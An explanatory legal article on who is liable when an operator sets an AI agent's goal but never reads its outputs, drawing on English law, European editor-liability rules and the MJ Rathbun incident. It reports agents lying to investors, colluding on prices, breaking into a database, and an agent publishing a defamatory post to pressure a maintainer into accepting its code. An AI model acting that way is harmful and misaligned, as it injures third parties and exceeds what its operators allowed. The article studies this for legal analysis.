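# Legal responsibility when an operator sets an AI agent's goal but never sees its outputs

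## What changes when someone sets the goal but never sees the outputs?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, posting articles, running code or paying out money. Its operator, the person or company that runs it, gives it an objective and some tools. In many set-ups, nobody reads the agent's outputs (its individual statements, decisions and actions) before they take effect. If an output harms someone, the injured person will want to know who is liable, meaning legally responsible for the harm and usually required to pay for it. Few cases about AI have reached the courts so far, so lawyers mostly reason from older rules about newspapers, employers, manufacturers and carelessness in general.

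The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of someone who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, picks a destination, finds a room within the budget and books the flights through a web browser. If the hotel also runs an agent, the two can settle the room and the price with hardly any human input. In the paper's next example, two competitors' agents collude on prices without either company knowing.

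At least one shop already runs in a similar way. Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage. According to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026), an agent named Luna decides on stock and pricing, hires the employees and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog.

Liability normally attaches to a person who did the harmful thing, or who knew about it and let it happen. An operator who sets a goal and never looks at the results appears to have done neither. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that uses an AI system for all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products win more business, and it sends them without any employee checking them first. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to make a false statement,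 knowingly or recklessly, to draw someone into certain financial agreements. The company knew that messages were going out, but not that any particular one was false. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and took that risk unreasonably. The company can reply that the system had a good record in testing and seemed very unlikely to lie. If the prosecutor can prove neither knowledge nor recklessness, nobody has committed the offence, even though investors signed agreements because of false statements. To keep the example simple, the Commission also assumes that the company "made" the statements, which is a big assumption when no human wrote or checked them.

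The Commission uses "liability gap" to mean a harm for which no person, human or corporate, is liable. It considers such gaps possible, and more likely as AI becomes more autonomous. It also notes that many harms caused by humans leave nobody liable, so a gap is a problem only if the reasons for imposing liability apply to it. Operators have an interest in finding gaps, and they will raise the autonomy defence, the argument that the defendant is not liable because the AI acted on its own, against almost every rule an injured person might use.

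### Why nobody can sue the agent

Only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can be a defendant, because only a legal person can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. AI systems do not have this status, so they cannot be sued or prosecuted, and any liability for what they do must fall on someone else.

Legal personality has little to do with how clever a system is. A company acquires it because a statute provides for it and someone files the papers, and a legislature could do the same for AI agents. The Law Commission raised the idea as a "perhaps radical" option without proposing it. *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, from Legal Futures, sets out the Commission's arguments for and against. Personality might fill liability gaps and encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, but it might also turn the agent into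 a "liability shield" for them. Both arguments rest on the fact that relieving the developer of liability leaves the victim with one fewer solvent defendant. A judgment against an agent would be worth nothing unless the agent held its own money, and a court would still have to decide what reasonable care means for a system that outperforms a human professional at some tasks and does worse at others.

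Proposed laws in two American states take opposite approaches to AI agents. Delaware officials have drafted a law to create an "artificial intelligence company", which an AI agent would manage under state supervision. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a legal identity for agents, but on the details it gives, the legal person would be the company rather than the agent that manages it. The company could own property and be sued in its own name, and would have a single human or corporate member. Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the draft in the state's General Assembly as of 19 November 2026. In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel is bringing a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

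### Who is left, and on what terms

That leaves the people and companies around the agent. The developer built the model or the agent software; the operator runs the agent and sets its goal; the user is someone who deals with it, such as a customer answering its email; and the injured third party may never have heard of any of them. "Developer" can refer to a chain of firms. In the Law Commission's example of a diagnostic tool, a healthcare provider hires a contractor, the contractor adapts another company's general-purpose model, and a specialist firm helps prepare the data. The provider can stop using the tool at any time but had little say in its design. The data firm may have influenced the diagnosis considerably without ever meeting a patient.

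A developer and an operator usually have a contract, in which they can agree in advance who bears which loss. A stranger who is harmed has no such agreement and must rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs, which imposes duties on people whether or not they have a contract.

Most of tort depends on fault, meaning that the claimant has to show the defendant acted carelessly or intentionally. The main fault rule is negligence, which requires a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, and a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss caused by the breach. Strict liability does not require carelessness. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot, thoroughly tested by its makers, that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can work out. The Commission thinks a court could well find the harm foreseeable, since even a very small risk can count and nobody need have predicted the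 exact mechanism. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty and the family's negligence claim fails. Under a strict rule for defective products, the makers could be liable despite their care, but the family would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Strict liability is the exception in English law. Where there is no contract, no fault and no strict rule, the loss lies where it falls, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, meaning that the victim bears it.

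Legal responsibility also depends on whose wrong it was. People usually answer for their own acts, but an employer also answers for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. This is vicarious liability, and it requires a wrongdoer other than the employer. A non-delegable duty can look similar, but it stays with the party that owes it. A hospital, for example, has its own duty to keep patients safe, whoever or whatever carries out the treatment. Companies can act only through others, so lawyers use the term "attribution" for treating somebody's act or knowledge as the company's own. A company's criminal liability often depends on attributing to it what a particular human did and thought.

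Finally, the same event can have civil, criminal and regulatory consequences, each with its own test. In a civil claim, the injured person sues, normally for money, and must prove the case on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and for most offences this includes proving a state of mind such as knowledge or intent. Regulators and professional bodies enforce their own rules and may be able to act before anyone has suffered a loss. Lawyers have, for example, filed AI-written arguments citing cases that do not exist. In the Law Commission's view, such a filing is almost certainly a breach of the lawyer's professional rules, may be negligence, and may even put the lawyer in contempt of court.

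### The UK Legal Statement

The Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026, is an attempt to apply English civil liability law to AI. The taskforce is a LawtechUK initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls (the senior civil judge in England and Wales), chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Jacob Turner wrote the statement with Matthew Lavy, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro and Isabel Barter, and they consulted eight other experts. Work began in December 2024, and a public consultation on a draft ran from 14 January to 13 February 2026.

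The Statement covers only unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales, so it leaves out criminal law. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists further exclusions: competition claims, the economic torts (such as inducing a breach of contract), intellectual property, data protection, the use of AI by public authorities, and how AI forms contracts. The Statement deals mainly with negligence, professional liability, vicarious liability, product liability and false statements.

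The taskforce's statement does not bind any court, and the taskforce warned readers that it is not legal advice. It may still carry weight. English judges have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptocurrency, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects courts to find this one persuasive too (*AI and liability*, 2026). Whittaker calls it authoritative but also sat on the expert group. Until judges start deciding cases, it is best read as a careful prediction of how they will rule.

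The taskforce defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and identified three features that cause legal problems: an unpredictable relation between inputs and outputs, reasoning that outsiders cannot follow, and limited user control over the output. It concluded that, in general, the common law (law that judges develop case by case) can cope by extending existing rules step by step. It was less sure about agents. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce acknowledged that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it hard to impose liability on AI providers unless tort law develops. An operator who sets a goal and never reads the outputs is near that end of the scale, so the general conclusion cannot be applied to that case with the same confidence.

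### One objective, four harms

Suppose a company sells subscriptions and has lost some of its customers. It obtains an agent from a developer, gives it a blog, an email account, a refund tool and access to the web, and types in one objective: "win back lapsed subscribers". Nobody at the company reads what the agent produces. Over the next few weeks the agent does the following:

- (a) It posts an article on the company's blog that makes a false and damaging claim about the founder of a rival business.
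- (b) It emails a former subscriber and promises a refund that the company's policy forbids.
- (c) It sends out a special offer and leaves older customers off the list.
- (d) It enters a partner company's database and deletes records there.

In each case the company set an ordinary goal, supplied the tools and chose not to look at the outputs. Nobody asked for a lie or a break-in. The people harmed are in very different positions, though. The founder had no prior relationship with the company, while the former subscriber has a written promise from it. The older customers may never find out that there was an offer. The partner probably has a contract covering its data, and may have logs showing how the agent got in.

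Several unknown facts could matter a lot: how the company tested the agent, whether the developer gave any warnings, whether the agent used a password it already had or found a weakness, and why the older customers dropped off the list. The agent may have picked them out by age, or by something that goes with age, such as how long ago they subscribed. The Legal Statement helps with only part of this. Its treatment of false statements bears on the blog post and to some extent on the refund, although whether the promise formed a contract is among the excluded questions. Discrimination is not among the subjects Whittaker lists, and any crime in the database episode is outside private law.

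The rules that might apply to these four events differ first in what a court examines. In negligence, it examines the operator's own conduct, most of which took place before the harmful output existed. Slaughter and May note the taskforce's suggestion that, for a chatbot's careless misstatements, courts should look at decisions in design, testing and deployment rather than at the output. In vicarious liability, a court examines someone else's conduct, and in product liability, it examines the condition of a product.

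Legal claims also differ in what the defendant had to know. Strict liability can require no knowledge at all. In negligence, the operator need not have foreseen the danger if a reasonable person in their place would have. Deceit, the civil wrong of lying to someone who then relies on the lie, requires that some human knew the statement was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. On A&O Shearman's reading of the Statement, that human need not have reviewed the particular message, provided that humans were sufficiently involved in setting the objectives or parameters of the communication. For an operator who wrote a one-line goal and did nothing more, the outcome may depend heavily on how much involvement counts as sufficient.

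Liability rules also differ in which losses they cover. The English strict rule on defective products covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. It does not cover damage to a founder's reputation or a discount that was never given.

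## When does an editor answer for an article nobody showed them?

Press law mainly covers damage to reputation, and it has long had to deal with people who publish things they have not read. The editor of a daily newspaper cannot check every line before it goes to print, and the owner may never open the paper. When a false and damaging article appears, the injured person may not know who wrote it, and the editor may truthfully say that nobody showed them the article.

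European legislatures have treated that reply differently. Sweden makes one named editor liable for everything in the paper, whether or not the editor read it. Belgium and Spain start with the writer and turn to others only if the writer cannot be pursued. Italy, Germany and Finland punish editors who failed to supervise. France holds the head of the publication liable first, but for broadcasts and websites only if the content had a fixed form before release. Most of these rules are criminal, because defamation (publishing something that harms a person's reputation) is still a crime in much of Europe. A prosecutor normally has to prove the defendant's state of mind, so an editor's ignorance is a better defence in a criminal case than in most civil claims, unless a special rule removes it.

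### Sweden: one named editor

The *Freedom of the Press Act* (1949), part of Sweden's constitution, requires every periodical to have a responsible editor, who answers for everything it publishes. The owner chooses the editor, who must be an adult human living in Sweden and may not be bankrupt. The owner then notifies a public authority and encloses the editor's declaration of acceptance. Without a registered editor, a periodical cannot get the certificate it needs to publish. Every issue must carry the editor's name.

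If an article amounts to a press offence, such as defamation or agitation against an ethnic group, chapter 8 makes the editor registered at the time of publication liable for it. The prosecutor does not have to show that the editor saw the article, because article 14 deems the editor to have known its content and allowed its publication. If a registered deputy was acting as editor, the deputy is liable instead. The editor can still defend the article on its merits. In a defamation case, for example, the editor has a defence if publishing the information was justifiable and the information was true or there were reasonable grounds for it.

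Printed matter can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit only under the Act's own rules, and those rules do not make the writer of a newspaper article liable for defamation. Courts are not allowed to ask who the writer was. Newspaper staff who reveal an anonymous author or source risk a fine or up to a year in prison. The main exceptions are espionage and similar crimes against the state, deliberately releasing secret official documents, and deliberately breaking certain duties of confidentiality.

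The editor carries the liability and in return can keep any item out of the periodical. Any restriction on this power is void. According to *Responsible editor*, a guidance page from the Swedish media authority Mediemyndigheten, it must be practically possible for the editor to review the material in advance. The editor may leave some of the reading to employees but remains solely responsible. So the editor must have been able to stop the article, but need not have read it to be liable.

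Sweden also makes the owner liable if the editor was appointed only for appearance's sake or was clearly incapable of exercising the power over content. If nobody can identify the owner, liability passes to the printer, and then to the distributor. The *Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression* (1991) applies much the same rules, including deemed knowledge, to broadcasting, recordings and many websites. Under that law, the person who is criminally liable must also pay damages, and the injured person can claim against the company that runs the service as well.

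### Belgium and Spain: start with the writer

Belgium chose almost the opposite rule when it became independent. In the Constitute Project's translation of the 1831 constitution, if the author is known and lives in Belgium, "the editor, printer or news agent cannot be prosecuted". Article 25 still contains the rule, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *The Belgian Constitution* has a better translation of the protected people as the publisher, the printer and the distributor. Lawyers call this cascade liability, because the next person in line answers only if the one before is unknown or lives abroad. As long as the writer is known and resident, the publisher is protected, even if they read the article and liked it.

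This constitutional rule was meant to stop private censorship. A printer who risks prison for a customer's text will read it first and refuse anything risky, so texts are censored without the state having to act. Belgian courts have applied the same order of liability to civil claims, so an injured person may be able to sue only a journalist with little money.

Article 30 of Spain's Penal Code sets out a longer cascade for crimes committed through the media. Prosecutors start with those who actually wrote the text and anyone who induced them to write it. Next come the directors of the publication or programme, then the directors of the publishing or broadcasting company, and finally the directors of the company that printed or recorded the material. Accomplices are exempt. Prosecutors move to the next group only when they cannot pursue anyone in the current one, for instance because the writer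 has absconded or lives outside Spain. They may not move on if the reason is that liability has been extinguished, as it is by death, so the director can be prosecuted if the writer flees but not if the writer dies.

In both countries, an editor's liability depends very little on how well they supervised. They escape liability if the writer is available and may be liable if the writer is not. The cascade is good at producing a defendant and protecting everyone else, but it gives editors little reason to check anything.

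### France: could the director have checked it?

French law also uses a cascade, but places the writer lower down. According to a government answer in the Assemblée nationale, articles 42 and 43 of the press law of 1881 make the publishing director the principal offender when an article is criminal, and its writer an accomplice. The writer becomes the principal only if there is no director or publisher to prosecute.

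This scheme did not suit radio and television, where nobody can check live speech before it airs. Article 93-3 of the 1982 law on audiovisual communication, which now also covers websites, therefore makes the publishing director the principal offender only if the message was "fixed" before it was communicated to the public. Failing that, the principal offender is the author, and failing the author, the producer, according to the text quoted by France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2011).

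A case about France Info, a round-the-clock news station, shows how much depends on the word "fixed". On 31 January 1997, a journalist on the station reported, based on a magazine article, that Michel Junot, a former deputy mayor of Paris, had supervised the deportation of a thousand Jews in 1942. Presenters spoke live and updated their bulletins between turns on air. The journalist and his colleagues repeated the item 62 times by the next morning, sometimes in slightly different words. Junot brought a criminal case for defamation against the journalist and Radio France's publishing director, and the courts found that the documents did not support the claim.

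The director argued that every bulletin had gone out live, so nothing had been fixed. The trial court accepted this for the first broadcast but not for the repeats. The appeal judges reasoned that repetition fixes content even without a recording, and that the station could have controlled a repeating bulletin "by making the necessary arrangements", noting that it had changed the wording the next morning. The Cour de cassation (1999), France's highest court for criminal cases, agreed. The director and the journalist were each fined 20,000 francs and together had to pay 50,000 francs in damages.

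The case then went to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Radio France and Others v. France* (2004), the court placed the facts halfway between recording and live broadcasting, and accepted the French reading as reasonably foreseeable. The director also made a more basic complaint, that the law presumed his guilt from his job. The court held that a criminal presumption is permissible if it stays within reasonable limits and leaves room for a defence. The director could still try to show that the content was not fixed or that the journalist had acted in good faith, which requires, among other things, a serious investigation. The presumption followed from a duty to check, and it applied only where the director had been in a position to check.

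In *Responsabilité du directeur de la publication en matière audiovisuelle* (2000), the criminal law professor Bernard Bouloc made the same point about the French judgment, that the rule is fair because the director was able to check the content. He added that if a repeated bulletin did not count as fixed, it would be hard to see what would, but a documentary recorded a week before broadcast plainly would. The applicants argued, fairly, that each presenter alone decided whether and how to repeat the story. The judges answered, in effect, that a director who knows how the station works can put a check between the first bulletin and the second.

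The producer's place at the end of the list led to a dispute over online messages. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's commentary on the case, the host of a discussion site complained that courts could convict him as "producer" for messages that users had posted without prior fixing, although a publishing director would have escaped liability. The Conseil upheld article 93-3 but ruled that hosts are not criminally liable merely because of a user's message whose content they did not know before it went online. For content that nobody could have checked, French law thus again made liability depend on what the person knew.

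### Italy, Germany and Finland: failure to supervise

Other countries keep the writer liable and create a separate offence for the editor. Article 57 of Italy's Penal Code punishes the responsible director of a periodical who fails to exercise the control needed to prevent crimes through its pages. The director is liable only if the failure was negligent and someone committed a crime in the periodical. The penalty is the one set for that crime, reduced by up to a third. A director who took part in the crime falls under the ordinary rules instead. Until a reform in 1958, the director was liable simply for holding the post.

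Under German state press laws, a responsible editor who intentionally or carelessly fails to keep criminal content out of the publication typically commits a lesser offence, unless the editor is already guilty as a participant in the crime. The usual maximum is one year in prison, and some states require more than ordinary carelessness. Under Finland's 2003 act on freedom of expression in the mass media, a responsible editor can receive only a fine for seriously neglecting the duty to manage and supervise editorial work in a way that contributes to an offence in the published content.

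These rules seem the fairest to editors, because they penalise something the editor did or failed to do. They are less certain to help the person the article harmed, since even a well-run newsroom can publish a libel. If a court accepts the publication of a criminal article as enough to show that supervision failed, the offence is close to Sweden's rule. If the prosecutor has to identify the missing check, the editor of a large paper with sensible procedures will usually be acquitted.

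### England: the owner who left the paper to an editor

English law's supervision test grew out of the liability of newspaper owners. In the early nineteenth century, most people assumed that an owner was civilly and criminally liable for any libel in the paper. The Spectator of 26 December 1829 reported that Frederick Pollock, defending a part-owner of the *Morning Journal*, had challenged this assumption. He argued that a man who took no part in managing the paper might owe damages but could not be a criminal.

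The Attorney General, Sir James Scarlett, and the judge, Lord Tenterden, gave three reasons for holding the owner liable. Owners supplied the means of publishing, they took the profits, and without this rule they could libel anyone they liked and pay some poor wretch to go to prison for it. Scarlett compared the owner to a man who gives another powder and shot, sends him out to rob and kill, and waits for the plunder. The magazine objected that Pollock's client was said to have neither advised the libel nor known about it. It asked whether a master is a poacher if he sends his servant out to shoot crows and the servant goes into a game preserve and shoots pheasants. Anyone who gives an editor or an AI agent a lawful task and stays away will want the magazine's comparison to apply.

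Parliament came some way towards Pollock's view in section 7 of the *Libel Act 1843*. Once the prosecution had shown a presumptive case of publication by somebody acting with the defendant's authority, the defendant could answer it by proving both that the publication took place without the defendant's authority, consent or knowledge, and that it did not arise from "want of due care or caution" on the defendant's part. Ignorance alone was therefore not enough.

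The section left unclear whether an owner who appoints an editor and tells him to print what he thinks fit has authorised everything he prints. *R v Holbrook*, decided in two stages in 1877 and 1878, was about owners in this position. A New Zealand lawyer explained the case in an 1880 letter to a newspaper, available on Papers Past as *Stead v. "Otago Daily Times" Company, Limited*. Both trial judges, Lindley and Grove, told their juries that a general authority to edit was enough to deprive the owners of the defence. On both applications for a new trial, Mr Justice Mellor agreed with them, but the majority, Lord Chief Justice Cockburn and Mr Justice Lush, did not. In the majority's view, authority to do a lawful thing implies that the person will do it lawfully, so the prosecution had to show that the owner had authorised the particular article.

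The letter's author had been advising a man named Stead, who was prosecuting the directors of the *Otago Daily Times*. After reading *Holbrook*, he warned Stead's solicitors that if the directors proved they had appointed a competent editor, the prosecution would need evidence of specific authority. He believed the directors had not known of the article until it appeared in print. He refused to conduct the trial, and the prosecution was dropped.

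*Holbrook* helped owners with the first part of section 7, but they still had to show due care. An early twentieth-century case from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), *Capper v. Wayman*, shows how an editor could fail to take it. According to the report in the New Law Reports, a sub-editor of the *Ceylon Standard* unlawfully published a special telegram belonging to a rival paper. The court accepted that a master is not responsible for a crime his servant commits in his absence and without his authority. But it upheld the view that the editor had acted wilfully, because he knew the sub-editor had been in trouble over the rival's telegrams before and had given him no instructions to prevent a repetition. The case was decided under a local ordinance and did not involve libel, but the court inferred a guilty mind from one earlier incident and the editor's failure to react to it.

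Section 7 of the *Libel Act 1843* now applies only to blasphemous libel in Northern Ireland. Parliament has abolished criminal defamation, and the question now arises for English editors under other offences. In *Aitken v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2015), the editor of a regional paper appealed to the High Court after he was fined £1,600 because the paper had named a school despite a court order protecting a child. He said the reporter had told neither him nor the newsdesk about the order, but this was no defence because the offence was one of strict liability. He argued on appeal that an editor is not a "person who publishes" a newspaper, and lost. Prosecutors had dropped the charge against the editor of a sister paper, apparently because he had been at a meeting in London at the time. Newer English reporting restrictions expressly apply to the proprietor, editor and publisher, but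 excuse anyone who was unaware of the offending material and had no reason to suspect it.

### The United States: whose knowledge counts?

The US Supreme Court took a different course in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). In 1960, the newspaper printed an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement that contained several errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. A local jury awarded $500,000 to the city commissioner in charge of the police, but the Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a public official can recover damages for a false statement about their official conduct only by proving "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

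In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's own news files contained reports that would have exposed the errors in the advertisement, but nobody had compared the two. The judges held that this did not prove that the newspaper knew. The people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have the necessary state of mind themselves, and they had relied on the good reputation of its sponsors, which was careless at most. A claimant under *Sullivan* has to show that a particular person had the knowledge, whereas Swedish law treats one editor as having it, even if that editor did not.

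A publisher who reads nothing is well protected under the American "actual malice" rule. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth of the statement, and a person who has not read a statement can hardly doubt it. But the Court held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice. The standard protects statements about public officials and public figures, and private individuals can usually succeed by proving negligence.

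### What the rules were for

Governments wanted a defendant they could find, so the English *Newspaper Publication Act* of 1798 required anyone publishing a newspaper to first give a sworn statement to the stamp duty commissioners. The statements were also useful in court. In an 1877 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, a speaker recalled that a certificate from the stamp office had once been conclusive proof of who owned and printed a paper. Parliament had since repealed that rule along with the stamp duty, and he complained about disgracefully run newspapers and the people they had wronged. In 1881, Parliament set up a new register of newspaper proprietors.

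A second reason in Sweden and Belgium was to avoid censorship. The Swedish act bars public authorities from examining printed matter before publication, and Article 25 of the Belgian constitution bans censorship and sets up the cascade. In return for giving up advance checks, both states could be fairly sure of having somebody to prosecute afterwards.

The Swedish system also protects sources and writers. A civil servant can speak to a reporter, and a reporter can write under a false name, because the injured person already has a defendant and doesn't need to know who they are. The Belgian order discourages anonymity, because a publisher who keeps the writer's name secret loses the protection of Article 25 and becomes liable. Some publishers will accept that for a good story. Swedish editors never face this choice, because they are liable either way.

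### The editor who went to prison for a living

Lord Tenterden and Scarlett feared that owners would hire someone to take the punishment. The *Spectator* replied in 1829 that this was already happening. It doubted that anyone in his senses believed the official editors of the *Beacon* and *John Bull* really edited them. It also predicted that treating owners more harshly would make such "men of straw" more common.

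The best-known examples came later, in Germany. The Imperial Press Act of 1874 made the responsible editor of a periodical punishable as the perpetrator of any crime an article contained, unless special circumstances ruled that out. Newspapers that expected prosecutions, above all the Social Democratic ones, appointed a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", a pun on the German expression that a prisoner "sits". He lent the paper his name and served the sentences while other people went on editing it. The state got its convictions, but the paper could continue as long as it found loyal people willing to go to prison.

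This was predictable, because punishing whoever held the title of editor gave publishers a reason to give it to someone without the power to decide. Several modern rules address this. Sweden passes liability to the owner if the editor was a front. Many German state press laws require a responsible editor whom prosecutors can pursue without restriction, which excludes a member of parliament protected by immunity. Italy has less need of such rules because its offence is failure to supervise, which is hard to prove against a director with no real control.

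### How far may a state go in punishing editors?

The European Court of Human Rights accepts that editors can be liable for other people's articles, but it limits the punishment. In *Belpietro v. Italy* (2013), the editor of *Il Giornale* had printed an article by a senator accusing named prosecutors of misconduct. An Italian court convicted him under Article 57 for failing to exercise control, gave him a suspended prison sentence and ordered him to pay substantial damages. The European Court accepted the conviction, reasoning that if editors did not have to check articles by members of parliament, politicians could defame anyone through the press. But it held that a prison sentence, even a suspended one, was disproportionate in a defamation case, and that combined with damages on this scale it breached the editor's right to freedom of expression.

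*Sallusti v. Italy* (2019) involved the editor of another daily, *Libero*, which had published false reports about a judge and a thirteen-year-old girl's abortion, even though other media had already corrected the story. The editor received a prison sentence of more than a year and spent some weeks under house arrest before the President of Italy commuted the rest to a fine. The court again found a violation, holding that prison for a media offence is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, such as hate speech or incitement to violence. In 2021, Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the country's mandatory prison terms for press defamation.

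The Radio France case passed both tests. The presumption depended on a real opportunity to check, the fine was modest, and the station had to broadcast a notice about the judgment every two hours for a day. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the judges unanimously found no breach of freedom of expression. A state may therefore presume that editors are responsible and fine them for a lapse, but it will rarely be allowed to imprison them.

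### A name, a veto and a limited amount of content

Responsible-editor rules work only if someone has accepted the job before the harm occurs, so extending them to other publishers, including AI agents, would require the same. Sweden goes furthest, with registration and a signed acceptance. A law that chose the editor afterwards from whoever was nearest would lose the system's main advantage, which is that the injured person knows from the masthead whom to sue.

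That person also needs the power to refuse publication. In France, a mayor is usually the publishing director of the municipal bulletin, which must by law carry columns by opposition councillors. The question was raised in the Assemblée nationale whether a mayor who could not stop a defamatory column might still be criminally liable for it. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has since held that a mayor may refuse a plainly defamatory column, so the mayor's power to refuse now roughly matches the mayor's liability.

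Finally, the content must be limited in amount and stay unchanged long enough for somebody to read it. Sweden's 1991 law shows where its drafters thought this condition failed. Its special liability rules don't cover live broadcasts of current events or of public performances arranged by someone else. For other live programmes, a statute may make the speakers liable for their own words. The law covers a website or other database only if nobody but its operator can alter the content, so it doesn't cover an open comment section. It also makes an allowance for old material, because an editor may inherit an archive of many thousands of articles. If an item has been online for more than a year, the editor can avoid liability by taking it down within two weeks of a complaint from the injured person or the Chancellor of Justice, the official who prosecutes press offences.

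## Who is the publisher when an AI agent writes and posts?

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun attacked a named person on a blog that had no responsible editor. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work through a computer's command line without supervision. It had its own account on GitHub, where programmers store code and propose changes to each other's projects.

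The agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. It had proposed a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the request because only human contributors could take on that task, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. Willison (2026) wrote on 12 February that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

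The agent's blog entry was about 1,100 words long. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh calls the entry defamatory and says it tried to shame him into accepting the code. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog.

### The operator's account

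An anonymous person later came forward as the operator. They described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent was to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and propose the fixes. The operator had also told it to create a website and blog frequently about its work, so that they could supervise it by reading the public blog instead of receiving messages.

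The operator did not supervise the agent much. By their own account, they sent it replies of five to ten words. When it reported a comment from another programmer, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered an attack on Shambaugh and had not reviewed the post before it appeared. When the agent told them about the negative reaction, they told it to "act more professional". They did not explain why they kept it running for six days after the post went up.

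The operator also published the agent's "soul" document, the plain-text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included lines such as "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It forbade the agent to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and allowed everything else. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw's standard version invites the agent to rewrite the file, and the operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing down and free speech first appeared or changed.

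### What the evidence proves

GitHub's public records confirm part of this story. Shambaugh used them to plot the account's activity, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. A human could hardly have kept that up, so software was very probably running the account. The entry appeared eight hours into this period, and the timing cannot show whether a human typed an instruction during those eight hours.

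The only direct evidence of the operator's instructions and lack of review is the operator's own statement, and the operator had reasons to play down their part. One line of the statement says that they *did* tell the agent what to say. This is probably a slip for "did not", since the line stands between two denials, but a lawyer cross-examining the operator would start there. The agent had separately posted its own copy of the soul document, which matches the operator's apart from a few missing lines at the end. Better evidence may no longer exist. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no AI company has a full record.

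Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and posted the entry without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. To support the first explanation, he cites the factual errors, writing too fast for a human, and the contrast between the agent's polished prose and the operator's misspellings. He also notes that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else. As evidence against it, he notes that the operator could have sent a message at any time, waited six days to come forward and may have invented the soul document. These estimates come from the man the entry attacked, although he does set out the evidence against his preferred explanation.

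Shambaugh thinks it matters little exactly how autonomous the agent was, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is true for the victim, but autonomy would matter a great deal in court, because an operator who ordered the entry plainly published it. The hard legal question arises only if the operator told the truth about not ordering it.

### Who publishes in English law

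A defamation claimant in England must prove publication, reference and serious harm, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025). Publication means communicating the statement to someone other than the claimant, and reference means that readers would take it to be about the claimant. The entry named Shambaugh and reached many readers. Its effect on the comments would be some evidence of serious harm, though the operator could argue that much of the entry was opinion.

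The claimant does not have to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was careless about whether it was. Truth is a defence, and the publisher has to prove it. So once a court decides the operator was a publisher, not having read the entry is a weak defence, and an operator who reads nothing will argue instead that someone or something else published it.

English judges have accepted similar arguments from internet companies. In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), the High Court refused to treat internet access providers as publishers of their customers' messages, because a publisher needs "knowing involvement in the process of publication of the relevant words". In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), it held that Google had not published the short extracts in its search results, which software had assembled without human input. In both cases, though, a human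 outside the company had written the words and the claimant could at least in theory pursue that person, whereas only the agent wrote the attack on Shambaugh.

In its draft Legal Statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce tried to use the traditional distinction between primary publishers, who create the defamatory material, and secondary publishers, who pass on material that others have created. It doubted that someone who creates an autonomous AI is a primary publisher of what the AI generates, and thought they were more likely to be a secondary publisher.

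The label matters because statutes protect secondary publishers. Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996, a person who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement has a defence if they took reasonable care and had no reason to believe they were contributing to a defamatory publication. Section 10 of the Defamation Act 2013 stops a court from hearing a claim against such a person unless it is not reasonably practicable to sue the author, editor or publisher. This creates a small cascade of liability, like the Belgian one, and assumes that a human or a company is primarily liable.

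The taskforce dropped the distinction in the final Statement, a change Mishcon de Reya consider perhaps the most significant in the text. Its reasons can only be inferred, but the old categories clearly fit AI badly. If the operator is only a secondary publisher, then the primary publisher is the agent, which nobody can sue, or there is none. Treating the operator as the creator is also a problem, because the operator may have had no idea what the text would be about.

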